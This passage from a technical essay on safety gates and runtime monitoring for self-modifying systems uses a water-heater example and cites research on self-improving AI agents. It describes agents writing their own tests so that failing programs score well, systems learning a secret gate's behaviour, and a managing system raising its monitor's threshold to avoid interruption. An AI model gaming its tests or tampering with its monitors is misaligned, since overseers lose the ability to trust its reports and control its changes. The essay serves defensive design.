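The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The mathematics forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure; chance would give 0.5. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance of resolving, and 5 of the other 70. A manager could use such forecasts to decide where to direct effort, but not whether an attempt is safe.

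Overconfidence can lead a model to make worse decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them and would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many bad contracts. Some models became more selective after seeing their failures, though none fully lost its overconfidence. A managing system could likewise choose sensibly among its options and still cause harm because its self-model is too optimistic.

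Engineers can correct overconfidence if it is consistent. If forecasts of 73% come true 35% of the time, engineers can relabel them as 35%. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts this way left an average gap of 0.01 between forecast and outcome, compared with 0.30 when they instructed the reviewer to hunt for bugs. But each correction applies to only one model and one kind of task, and rescaling does not improve the ranking.

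Forecasts can also remain poor well into a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked research agents for their confidence at every step of long tasks. The AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier confidence was about a plan they had dropped. Confidence at the end can help an agent decide whether to redo a literature search, but it comes too late for a heater that has already released the water.

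Training can improve these forecasts somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. The agent learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail.

### Why success on easy cases proves little

Suppose the heater makes 1,000 forecasts, of which 990 concern ordinary flow and 10 concern a sudden collapse in flow. One self-model is accurate everywhere, and another is equally accurate at ordinary flow but wrong in all ten collapses. With 95% intervals, the accurate model should miss about 50 times and the faulty one about 60. The standard deviation of these counts is about 7, so the overall count could easily fail to distinguish the models. Scoring the ten collapses separately would distinguish them, because the faulty model misses all ten, while an accurate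 model would miss three or more only about 1% of the time.

More tests under ordinary conditions would not help, because both models make the same forecasts under those conditions. Engineers need to score the forecasts separately for each dangerous condition, and they have to create those conditions deliberately, for example by closing a valve while the outflow runs into a drain.

A self-report that never changes can also look accurate. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, one model predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. That prediction would score well in a subject where the model rarely gave up correct answers, but it carries no information about which subjects the model is weak in.

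Even when a system recognises that a task is harder, it may not lower its confidence enough. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on two sets of computer tasks before starting. All of them gave lower estimates for the harder set, but their success rates fell further. Overconfidence rose from 38 to 41 percentage points in the worst model and from 13 to 15 in the best. These increases are small, but they mean that a correction fitted on the easier tasks would be too small for the harder ones.

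### Limits in principle

Some forecasts fail because the system reads them. If a program reads a forecast of its next action and then does the opposite, every forecast shown to it will be wrong, however good the forecaster. An observer who keeps the forecast hidden from the program can still predict its actions perfectly.

A safety feature can have the same effect by accident. Suppose the heater's normal, large gains produce a peak of 93 °C and its cautious gains produce a peak of 80 °C. It switches to the cautious gains whenever it receives a forecast above 90 °C. If the forecast is 93 °C, the heater switches and the water peaks at 80 °C. If the forecast is 80 °C, the heater keeps the large gains and the water peaks at 93 °C.

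A gradual response can avoid this trap. Suppose the peak would be 92 °C without any response, and the heater lowers it by half of whatever amount the forecast exceeds 84 °C. If the forecast is p, the actual peak is

92 − ½(p − 84).

This equals p when p is about 89.3 °C, so a forecast of 89.3 °C remains correct after the heater has reacted to it.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove a broader restriction. They assume a finite system that is separable from a finite environment, meaning that each has its own internal state (in quantum terms, the two are not entangled) and that they exchange information only across a boundary with limited capacity. They treat measurement as a comparison with a physical standard inside the system, just as a ruler gives meaning to a length.

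Under these assumptions, a system cannot use such a standard to determine the complete input-output behaviour of that standard or of any other standard in the system. Nor can one component do this for another. The proof is by counting: a useful standard needs more internal parts than the number of bits it can read, so its readings cannot fully describe it. Every self-model is therefore incomplete, in that the system can receive inputs that the model does not predict, and adding another supervisory layer does not change this.

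For ordinary machines, Fields and colleagues connect this to an older theorem by Edward Moore that no finite series of tests can determine what an unknown black box does. A heater controller, for example, might behave normally for 1,000 setpoint changes and differently on the next. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that even a program's text does not, in general, reveal its full behaviour. This limit also applies to gates. They conclude that in a system that edits itself, the part that makes a change cannot fully determine the change's effects, either beforehand or afterwards.

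Fields and colleagues then argue that systems cannot, in general, test their self-models empirically. This is convincing if testing means establishing that a model is complete. It would be wrong about individual forecasts, since the heater can compare a forecast of 84 °C with its thermometer. The theorem also covers every system that meets its assumptions, including simple machines whose behaviour engineers predict very well, so engineers cannot use it to identify systems that are too unpredictable to deploy. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have and use approximate self-models, provided they learn them under supervision from the environment. Scoring by outside engineers is one form of such supervision.

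Approximate forecasts can be enough, because the heater's behaviour only has to stay within bounds. If the heater forecasts a peak of 84 °C and engineers have shown that the error in those conditions is almost always below 3 °C, they can allow the change.

Conditional forecasts also avoid much of the problem of a forecast changing the action it predicts. If the heater forecasts that the water will reach 93 °C and then changes its settings in response, the forecast becomes false. A forecast that the water would reach 93 °C with the large gains at this flow stays true whether or not the heater installs those gains. As with presets that are safe only under stated conditions, the heater has to be able to measure those conditions so that it can detect when a forecast no longer applies.

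## Checking a change before it takes effect

The heater's self-model can forecast what new gains will do, but the forecast may be wrong, so the gains need a check before they are installed. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. Its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change. It can also reject safe changes that would have improved the system. A gate that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless, so engineers have to measure both kinds of error.

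Four kinds of gate offer different guarantees:

| Gate | How it decides | What acceptance guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation suite | Runs the changed system through a list of scenarios | The system passed those scenarios in the simulator | The danger is not on the list, or the simulator is inaccurate |
| Run-time model checking | Examines every path through a model that uses current measurements | The model meets the requirement | The model or the measurements are wrong |
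| Statistical classifier | Predicts safety from features of the change, after learning from labelled examples | Unsafe changes pass at a known rate, if new proposals resemble the examples | The errors add up over many changes |
| Proof | Accepts a change only with a valid proof that it is safe | The change is safe if the proof's assumptions are true | An assumption is false, or many safe changes have no proof |

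### Simulation suites

Before installing new gains, the heater might run them through 50 simulated scenarios, including slow flow, cold inflow and a half-closed valve, and reject them if the outflow becomes hazardous in any scenario. Engineers don't need a theory of why the gains work to use this test, but a pass is no evidence about limescale or any other condition the scenarios leave out.

Searching for changes that pass makes this weakness worse. Suppose the managing system generates 1,000 sets of gains, of which 50 are unsafe, and the suite catches 98% of the unsafe ones. On average, one unsafe set gets through along with about 950 safe ones. A random choice among them would almost certainly be safe, but the managing system selects for fast heating. The fastest set may well be the unsafe one, because its large gains heat the water quickly but cause an overshoot in some situation that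 the suite leaves out.

### Model checking at run time

A model checker examines every path through a model instead of a sample of scenarios. Engineers describe the system as a set of states, with probabilities of moving between them, and the checker calculates whether the model meets a requirement.

Suppose the heater sends its shut-off command to a valve by radio, and tries up to three times. The command must get through with a probability of at least 0.995. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the command fails only when all three attempts fail, so

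probability of success = 1 − (1 − p)³.

At the radio's normal power, p is 0.9, so the probability of success is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, which meets the requirement. The managing system then proposes a power-saving mode that lowers p to 0.8. The probability of success would fall to 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, so the gate rejects the change.

Power-saving mode with four attempts would pass, with a success probability of 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984. But if each attempt takes 0.6 seconds, the fourth ends after 2.4 seconds, and the water may have been above 90 °C for longer than the permitted 2 seconds. The model therefore has to include time, or the gate will approve a change that lets the command arrive too late.

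Real models can have too many states to check in advance, but Cheng and colleagues note that measurements rule out many of them once the system is running. ENTRUST, a method for building assurance cases for self-adaptive software, uses this kind of runtime checking.

The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. If the monitor has recorded 18 successes in 20 attempts, it estimates p as 0.9. A radio with a true p of 0.82, too low to meet the requirement, would do at least that well about 27% of the time.

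The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose interference blocks the radio completely 2% of the time, and 8.2% of attempts fail the rest of the time. Each attempt still succeeds about 90% of the time overall, but the probability that three attempts get the command through is only 0.979. A gate that used only the average would accept this radio.

### Classifiers and the risk budget

A classifier learns from changes that engineers have labelled safe or unsafe, then predicts the label of a new change. It is fast because it doesn't need to simulate the change or explore a model. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculated how many safe changes such a classifier can accept without exceeding a limit on total risk.

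Suppose the classifier gives each change a score, with higher scores for changes that look safer. The scores of unsafe changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of safe changes follow the same distribution shifted up by Δ, the separation. The two distributions overlap, so some unsafe changes score higher than some safe ones.

The gate accepts every change that scores above a threshold t. Let Φ(x) be the share of the standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The false acceptance rate is δ = 1 − Φ(t), so choosing δ sets the threshold at t = −Φ⁻¹(δ). The share of safe changes that the gate accepts is then

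1 − Φ(t − Δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other rule using the same scores can accept more safe changes at the same δ.

Suppose the heater will consider 100 changes, and its engineers set a total risk budget of 0.1, the sum of the false acceptance rates for all 100 decisions. Even if every proposal were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would be less than 10%. Dividing the budget equally is best, because each extra unit of risk allotted to one change brings less benefit than the last. That gives δ = 0.1/100 = 0.001 for each change.

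Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) is about −3.09, a separation of 1 gives Φ(−3.09 + 1) = Φ(−2.09), or about 0.018. The gate accepts only 1.8% of the safe changes. A classifier needs a much larger separation to be useful with this budget:

| Separation Δ | Safe changes accepted at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 82% |

More proposals help very little if the budget stays the same. With a separation of 1, the gate would accept on average 1.8 of 100 safe proposals, and only 5.5 of 10,000. Scrivens also proves a limit for systems that run forever. If δ falls quickly enough from one change to the next, for example in proportion to 1/n² for the nth change, the expected number of accepted safe changes is finite, so the system eventually stops improving. The proof does not cover some budgets that shrink more slowly, but the calculation for a fixed number of changes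 still applies to them.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates on a neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. One gate accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Another, which engineers would retrain as new data arrived, rejected every change after step 42. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly also failed on new changes. In three other simulated machines, the separation between safe and unsafe changes was 0.06 to 0.09.

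All 18 gates failed Scrivens's standard, which requires the total risk to stay finite over an endless series of changes while the system keeps improving. Any gate with a constant false acceptance rate above zero fails it. The small separations are more informative because they show that these classifiers would be poor gates even for a short series of changes.

The risk budget can be too pessimistic. If engineers know that only one proposal in ten is unsafe, 100 proposals contain about ten unsafe ones. A δ of 0.01 then gives an average of 0.1 unsafe acceptances and, at a separation of 1, lets 9.2% of safe changes through. But a self-modifying system may change how it generates proposals, which may also change the share that are unsafe.

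Collecting more evidence about each change helps much more. If engineers combine n tests with independent errors, the separation grows from Δ to Δ√n. Twenty tests with a separation of 1 each give a combined separation of about 4.5, which lets the gate accept 92% of safe changes at a δ of 0.001. The limit Scrivens calculated therefore applies to a gate with a fixed amount of information. Extra tests would not help if they all left out limescale.

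The limit also doesn't apply when the safe and unsafe options don't overlap, or when there are few enough options for engineers to check each one. For example, engineers could check all ten presets on a heater instead of using a classifier to predict which are safe.

### Proving that nearby changes are safe

Scrivens avoids the limit by accepting only changes that are close to a design already known to be safe. Suppose the heater's current gains keep the outflow at or below 84 °C in every scenario in the operational domain. This leaves a margin, m, of 6 °C below the limit. Suppose engineers can also prove that moving the gains by a distance d, with P, I and D as coordinates, changes the temperature at any moment by at most 12 × d degrees. The number 12 is a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how quickly a result can change as the settings change. The gate accepts any gains within a radius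 of

r = m / L = 6 / 12 = 0.5

of the current ones. Gains less than 0.5 away can raise the temperature by less than 12 × 0.5 = 6 °C, so the water stays below 90 °C. Checking a proposal requires only a measurement of distance. The accepted region is called a ball because it contains everything within a given distance of its centre.

This gate also sorts changes into two groups, but it avoids the limit on classifiers because the ball contains no unsafe changes. A learned classifier that accepted only changes inside the ball would avoid it too. Avoiding the limit depends on a proof that a region is safe.

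The drawback is that the changes must be small. In the robot experiment, the ball gate accepted all 500 proposals, but they were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. It accepted none of the proposals at that larger size. To make a larger total change, the system can test a new design thoroughly and draw another ball around it. Scrivens used ten successive balls to improve the control of a simulated arm. In one example run where the arm had to avoid obstacles, the safety margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and the last few balls were so small that the arm hardly improved.

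The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant being large enough. Scrivens proved values for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but they were very conservative. The proved constant was about 13 times the estimate from trials for the 240-parameter controller and about 770 times for the largest, and the balls shrank by the same factors.

An estimated constant allows larger balls but may be too low. Scrivens estimated the constants in the obstacle experiment from trials and added a safety factor of 2.5. Four of the five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks, which a correct constant would have ruled out.

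Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model, counting a changed version as safe if its error measure on ordinary text stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the ball were safe, but only 8 of 100 versions outside it were unsafe, so this was an easy test. Scrivens had estimated the constant by changing 147,456 parameters in random directions, then multiplied it by five for safety. With that many parameters, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/384 of the steepest slope (384 is the square root of 147,456). Training follows steep slopes, so a factor of five may be far too small.

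The proof also depends on a suitable definition of safety. In an experiment with a larger language model, a test with ten harmful prompts found no problems during 200 training steps. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and the final model counted as unsafe. If a design passed only an inadequate test, being similar to it is not good evidence that a new design is safe.

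### Programs that react to the gate

Even a gate with unlimited computing power cannot get every decision right if any program can be proposed. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* using a program that consults the gate about itself.

Suppose a gate always reaches a decision, accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. The current program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. Someone then proposes a program q that does the following:

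1. It runs the gate on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, q is no better than the current program, and if it rejects q, q is an improvement, so no gate can get this case right. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to several possible workarounds. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, rather than judge them all, still fails for some proposal generator. Nor can there be a gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time, because an ordinary program could simulate every possible set of choices and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover gates that consult people, though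 this doesn't show that people would do better.

The theorem rules out only a perfect gate. A gate can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every change, and a useful gate can accept some improvements while missing others.

Time limits remove the paradox. Suppose an improvement is now a program that outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can run each proposal for T steps, so whether a proposal is an improvement becomes decidable, meaning that a program can always answer the question correctly in finite time. The paradoxical program has to run the gate, which itself takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The gate also needs limits on the number of proposals and the time taken to generate them.

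This helps with safety because engineers can often write the requirement with a time limit. The heater's gate can simulate two minutes of operation and check whether the outflow becomes hazardous, but it cannot establish what an arbitrary controller will do over the next ten years.

A gate that tests changes under a time limit can let the system get worse even if it is right about the test score every time. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves every task, but too slowly to score on any of them. Suppose there are ten tasks, and each update makes the program fast enough to score on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional check with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

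### From the Gödel machine to test scores

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. The proof must show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for other changes. According to Moser and colleagues, a check that relies on such proofs avoids false acceptances if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements because it cannot prove that they are improvements.

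Usually nobody can prove that a change to a complicated learning system will help, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests instead. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this system, much like the hyperagents that followed it, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system scores each new version on programming tasks.

Liu and colleagues changed how agents decide what to edit. Their agents can look for a weakness that appears in several tasks, or compare a failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. This approach raised the score of an agent built on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B language model from 50.8% to 93.3% on 225 programming exercises, without changing the model. The improved agent code scored 96.9% with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Test scores can therefore guide a system to large improvements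 without anyone proving in advance that the changes will help. But these scores measure programming ability, so a higher score doesn't show that the system is safer.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, offer a compromise between proof and test scores. Their gate requires strong statistical evidence that a new version is better than the current one on a stated measure. It also limits the total chance of ever accepting a version that is no better. If the total is 5%, the gate can allow a chance of

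0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

for the kth test. This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. The gate has to use valid evidence for each test and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The later tests need more evidence. Suppose a new version raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, and engineers want a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, about 59,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 126,000 for the hundredth. In Scrivens's calculation, the gate has a fixed amount of information, so it must reject more safe changes as the budget shrinks. Wu and colleagues' gate can keep accepting safe changes if engineers can do more testing.

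One experiment tested the gate on a program that calculates areas under curves. Accepting any change that looked better on eight test cases led to at least one bad decision in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate made no bad decisions but needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% chance of error on every test also made no bad decisions, and it needed fewer comparisons. The total error budget provided a guarantee that the simpler gate lacked, but no practical advantage in this experiment.

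They also ran the gate on an image classifier, though for only two decisions. The gate accepted a version that improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It then rejected one that had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no improvement on 25,000 fresh comparisons.

The guarantee covers average performance, which can hide rare disasters, so engineers using the method for safety would have to apply the test to the hazard itself.

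### Agents that write their own tests

A test score is useful only if the test measures what people care about, and a system that writes its own tests can make them too easy. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and its tests. The researchers measured the program's real performance separately, under slightly altered game conditions that the model never saw.

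Seven models played the five games, producing 35 final programs. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play. In Pong, six of the seven programs got the lowest possible score but scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on their own tests. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake into its program and its tests.

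Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test that compared each new program with the current one. If the new program was clearly worse, the system restored the old program and its tests. The model received only the accept-or-reject result. In Breakout, this improved the average final score for all six models tested. Gemini-3-Flash's average, for instance, rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5.

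Some of this improvement came from keeping old versions rather than from the hidden test. In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of proposals under three different rules:

| Rule | Average final score | Average fall from best score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every proposal | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Use the model's own tests and keep the old version after a rejection | 13.9 | 0.5 |
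| Use a hidden test and keep the old version after a rejection | 15.4 | 0.4 |

The models' own tests produced about four-fifths of the improvement, so the models could evidently detect some bad changes, even though their scores were a poor guide to real performance. The remaining difference may still matter for a machine that could hurt someone, and the 15 programs that did worse than random play show how misleading self-written tests can be.

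Revealing the hidden test's scores seemed to weaken it. The average final score fell for five of the six models and stayed the same for the sixth. The largest fall was from 35.1 to 12.7. But each average came from only three runs, and the results varied widely, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A hidden test can also be wrong. In one run, a new program scored 14.2 on the hidden test, up from 12.7 for the previous program, but its real performance was worse, at 13.8 instead of 17.6. The gate accepted it and then rejected 19 later proposals because none did well enough against its inflated score.

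### When old test results stop being valid

A program can pass a good test and later become unsafe because its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise small programs that checked whether a user had permission to do something. One program saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changed, and it passed every test. The researchers then made some permissions depend on another user's permission. Someone could now withdraw the other user's permission without changing the first user's token, and the program would continue to allow forbidden actions.

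The researchers ran 48 series of changes using parts of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the selection process kept using old test scores, it continued to select an unsafe program up to the hundredth edit in 22 of the series, even though the archive in each of those series already contained a correct alternative. The unsafe program had better old scores because it used fewer resources to run.

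Retesting the archive fixed this. In a matched comparison after 60 edits, all 48 selected programs were fully correct on the updated tests. But three of the 48 were unsafe when the researchers combined events in ways the tests had not covered.

Which program engineers check also matters. Requiring the program that the model edits next to pass the new tests did not stop an unsafe program from running, but requiring the running program to pass them did, at least on the updated tests. The heater's gate should therefore recheck the installed gains when the water supply or hardware changes, even if the managing system has not proposed anything new.

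Rejecting a bad proposal also does not help if the current program is already unsafe. In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave two models 42 programs that had failed their tests. For some of these programs, all the model's proposed repairs failed too. In every such case, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, whereas returning to the original correct program restored safety. An old version is a suitable replacement only if it passes the current tests. If no old version passes, the system should pause, provided that pausing is safe.

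Self-improvement still helped with these checks in place. In the main study, programs that had to pass the full tests ended up fully correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That saving excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed it if a program runs only briefly. The tasks were also small, and the researchers could define exactly which actions were allowed, so a delivery robot or pacemaker would be much harder to test.

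### Who should write the tests

People responsible for safety should write the tests a change must pass before it takes effect, or approve tests from a source independent of the system. The tests, the program that runs them and the record of their results belong in the core that only people can change. A system that verifies itself while it runs, as Landauer wants, can still run the tests without being allowed to write them.

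The system can also write its own tests, as long as they can only add grounds for rejecting a change. If a change has to pass both the official tests and the system's, a poor test from the system may block an improvement, but it cannot let through a change that the official tests would have stopped. Engineers can review the system's tests and add the useful ones to the official set.

The requirements should be visible to the system. The heater needs to know its temperature limit, or it will waste proposals on gains that have no chance of passing. The following should stay hidden:

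- the exact test scenarios, including the flows, temperatures and times at which valves close
- the scores and the reasons for individual failures
- any tolerance that the gate allows for small losses in performance

Safety engineers and investigators should still be able to see all of these. The system should receive only an acceptance or rejection from the final gate. It can get detailed feedback from a separate set of practice tests, because a yes or no does little to help it fix a fault.

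Moser and colleagues warn that a system can learn how a secret gate behaves even from answers like these. Twenty answers can form about a million different patterns of acceptance and rejection. Engineers should therefore replace hidden scenarios regularly, and add new ones when the system's surroundings or hardware change. This is easy for a water heater with an internet connection. A Mars rover could carry sealed tests written before launch, but it might meet conditions that those tests don't cover long before anyone on Earth can send new ones.

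## Limiting the damage when a check or model is wrong

A gate with a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand will eventually let an unsafe change through, and limescale can make a self-model inaccurate after engineers have tested it. The system therefore needs protection that still works when a bad change is already running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and verification all provide evidence about a machine with learned parts, but that none alone can guarantee its makers have anticipated all the behaviour it will meet. The paper recommends adding run-time assurance, which means checking the machine as it operates and overriding it before it reaches an unsafe state.

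### The Simplex architecture

The usual basis for run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. A self-modifying system does much the same whenever it installs a change. The architecture has three parts:

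- **The high-performance controller** does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. In the heater, this is the PID controller with whatever gains the managing system last installed.
- **The fallback** is a controller simple enough to verify thoroughly. It can be as plain as a relay that cuts the power.
- **The safety monitor** measures the state of the machine and hands control to the fallback when that state comes too close to danger.

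The high-performance controller can be complicated or badly wrong because safety depends on the other two parts. For the heater, engineers have to verify a thermometer, a comparison and a relay, and they don't need to verify them again when the gains change. If the managing system cannot affect these parts, changing the gains is a Type 0 adaptation.

*GURU* (2026) applies the same pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents that help engineer and operate critical systems. Learned agents do most of the work, validated programs such as collision-avoidance algorithms act as fallbacks, and a rules engine switches between them.

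### Working out when to switch

The monitor has to act before the water reaches 90 °C, because neither the sensor nor the heater responds instantly. Suppose that, at full power and with almost no cold water flowing in, the water warms by at most 0.5 °C a second. The sensor lags 2 seconds behind the water, the monitor reads it every half second, and the relay takes another half second to open. The total delay is therefore up to 3 seconds. After the power goes off, heat stored in the element warms the water by up to 1 °C more. The sensor can also be wrong by 0.5 °C.

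Let v be the fastest possible rise in temperature, t the total delay, c the rise after the power goes off, and e the sensor error. The monitor should cut the power when the sensor shows

90 − (v × t) − c − e = 90 − (0.5 × 3) − 1 − 0.5 = 87 °C.

If these four figures are right, the water never exceeds 90 °C, whatever the controller does.

When the outflow exceeds 90 °C, Diemert and Weber's version of the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds. With this sensor, that would be too late, because the valve would close up to 3 seconds after the water passed 90 °C and the hazard begins after 2 seconds. The monitor would have to act at a reading of 89 °C. That is still 2 °C higher than the limit without a valve, because the valve keeps the hot water in the tank while it cools.

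A lower switching point is safer but interrupts the heater more often. With a setpoint of 85 °C and a switching point of 87 °C, gains that produce a peak of 86 °C would never trigger a switch, while gains that produce a peak of 89 °C would trigger one almost every time. Frequent switches are a useful warning that the managing system is choosing gains too close to the limit.

The switching point also depends on what engineers can prove. If they could show only that the water warms by at most 1 °C a second and rises by at most 2 °C after the power goes off, the formula would give 84.5 °C. The heater could then never reach a setpoint of 85 °C, even if the real figures were much lower.

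A fallback's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring the machine back under control. The high-performance controller can use only the part of this region that engineers have certified. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for path-following mobile robots that works out the safe region for current conditions while the robot runs. The system can also switch between several fallbacks so that the high-performance controller can operate in more states.

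The heater could do something similar. If a steady flow of cold water limits the rise to 0.2 °C a second, the switching point goes up to 87.9 °C. But this is safe only if the flow cannot collapse during the 3-second delay.

Jäger and colleagues tested their design with a controller trained by behavioural cloning, or imitating recorded examples. The architecture kept the robot safe both when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the learned controller made mistakes. This is good evidence that a simple fallback can protect a robot from a controller nobody has verified, at least for path following and the kinds of fault tested.

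They also compare Simplex with safety filters, which correct individual commands instead of replacing the whole controller. A filter interferes less, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and it can cause chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth.

### When a fallback does not help

Simplex needs a safe state that the machine can reach. The heater has one, because cold water is harmless. But a pacemaker and the control system of an aircraft returning from the edge of space have to keep working. In such machines the fallback has to perform the essential job, so it is more complicated and harder to verify.

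The monitor must also measure the hazard in time. If the heater's sensor were far down the pipe and lagged by 20 seconds, the total delay would be 21 seconds and the switching point would fall to 78 °C, so the heater could not be used for hotter water. Monitoring a delivery robot is harder because no simple sensor can detect that it is about to drive off the pavement. Its monitor has to recognise the pavement's edge, and may fail to do so in the same conditions that cause the main system to fail.

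A fault shared by the monitor and the controller can disable the monitor just when it is needed. Suppose both use the same temperature sensor, and it starts to read 3 °C low. The monitor will cut the power when the water is really at 90 °C, and the water can then reach 92.5 °C. A second sensor of the same make might drift in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating parts leaves a machine open to correlated faults and design errors, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the risk. *GURU* cites operating experience from the nuclear industry, where the main worry was software faults common to every identical copy, and the established defence was to use differently designed copies. The heater's monitor could use a bimetallic switch, a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the circuit without any software.

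The last danger is that the managing system can alter the monitor. Larger gains help it meet its speed goal, and it could use them without interruption if it raised the monitor's switching point. An instruction not to touch the monitor is therefore weak protection. The heater's monitor should have its own sensor, power supply and processor, and the managing system should be unable to write to any of them.

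The safe controller can still send information to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this with limited information to avoid unnecessary switches. The heater's monitor could similarly report how many degrees remain before it will act. Engineers also need to test the monitor regularly, for example by running hot water into a drain, because a monitor that never acts may be broken.

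### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made almost 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. On 15 November 1967, the third of the three aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, and the only one as of 2014.

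#### How the controller set its gains

A small movement of the tail surfaces turns an aircraft sharply in dense air but does almost nothing near the edge of the atmosphere. The X-15's controller had to damp unwanted rotation in both conditions, so its gain, the number of degrees the tail surfaces moved for each degree per second of rotation, had to be low in dense air and high in thin air.

The other two aircraft used fixed gains. The third had Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that found the right gain by experiment. It was designed to raise the gain until the control loop was about to oscillate, then hold it there. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) calls this level the critical gain. The method needed neither air measurements nor accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

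Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain the mechanism. A filter picked out vibrations near the frequency at which the loop naturally oscillated, and the controller compared their size with a fixed reference:

gain error = size of the vibration − reference

When the result was positive, a motor turned the gain down. When it was negative, the motor turned the gain up.

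This method could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some vibration at the filter's frequency. They increased the measured vibration, so the controller lowered the gain unnecessarily. But a large, slow signal could saturate the electronics, pushing them to their limit and hiding the small vibration on top of it. The controller then measured no oscillation and kept raising the gain. Above the critical value, the loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could. The oscillation then sustained itself, which engineers call a limit cycle.

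NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch commands saturated them, using all the surfaces' available movement and leaving none for roll.

#### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed the sequence of events:

| Time after launch | Event |
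|---|---|
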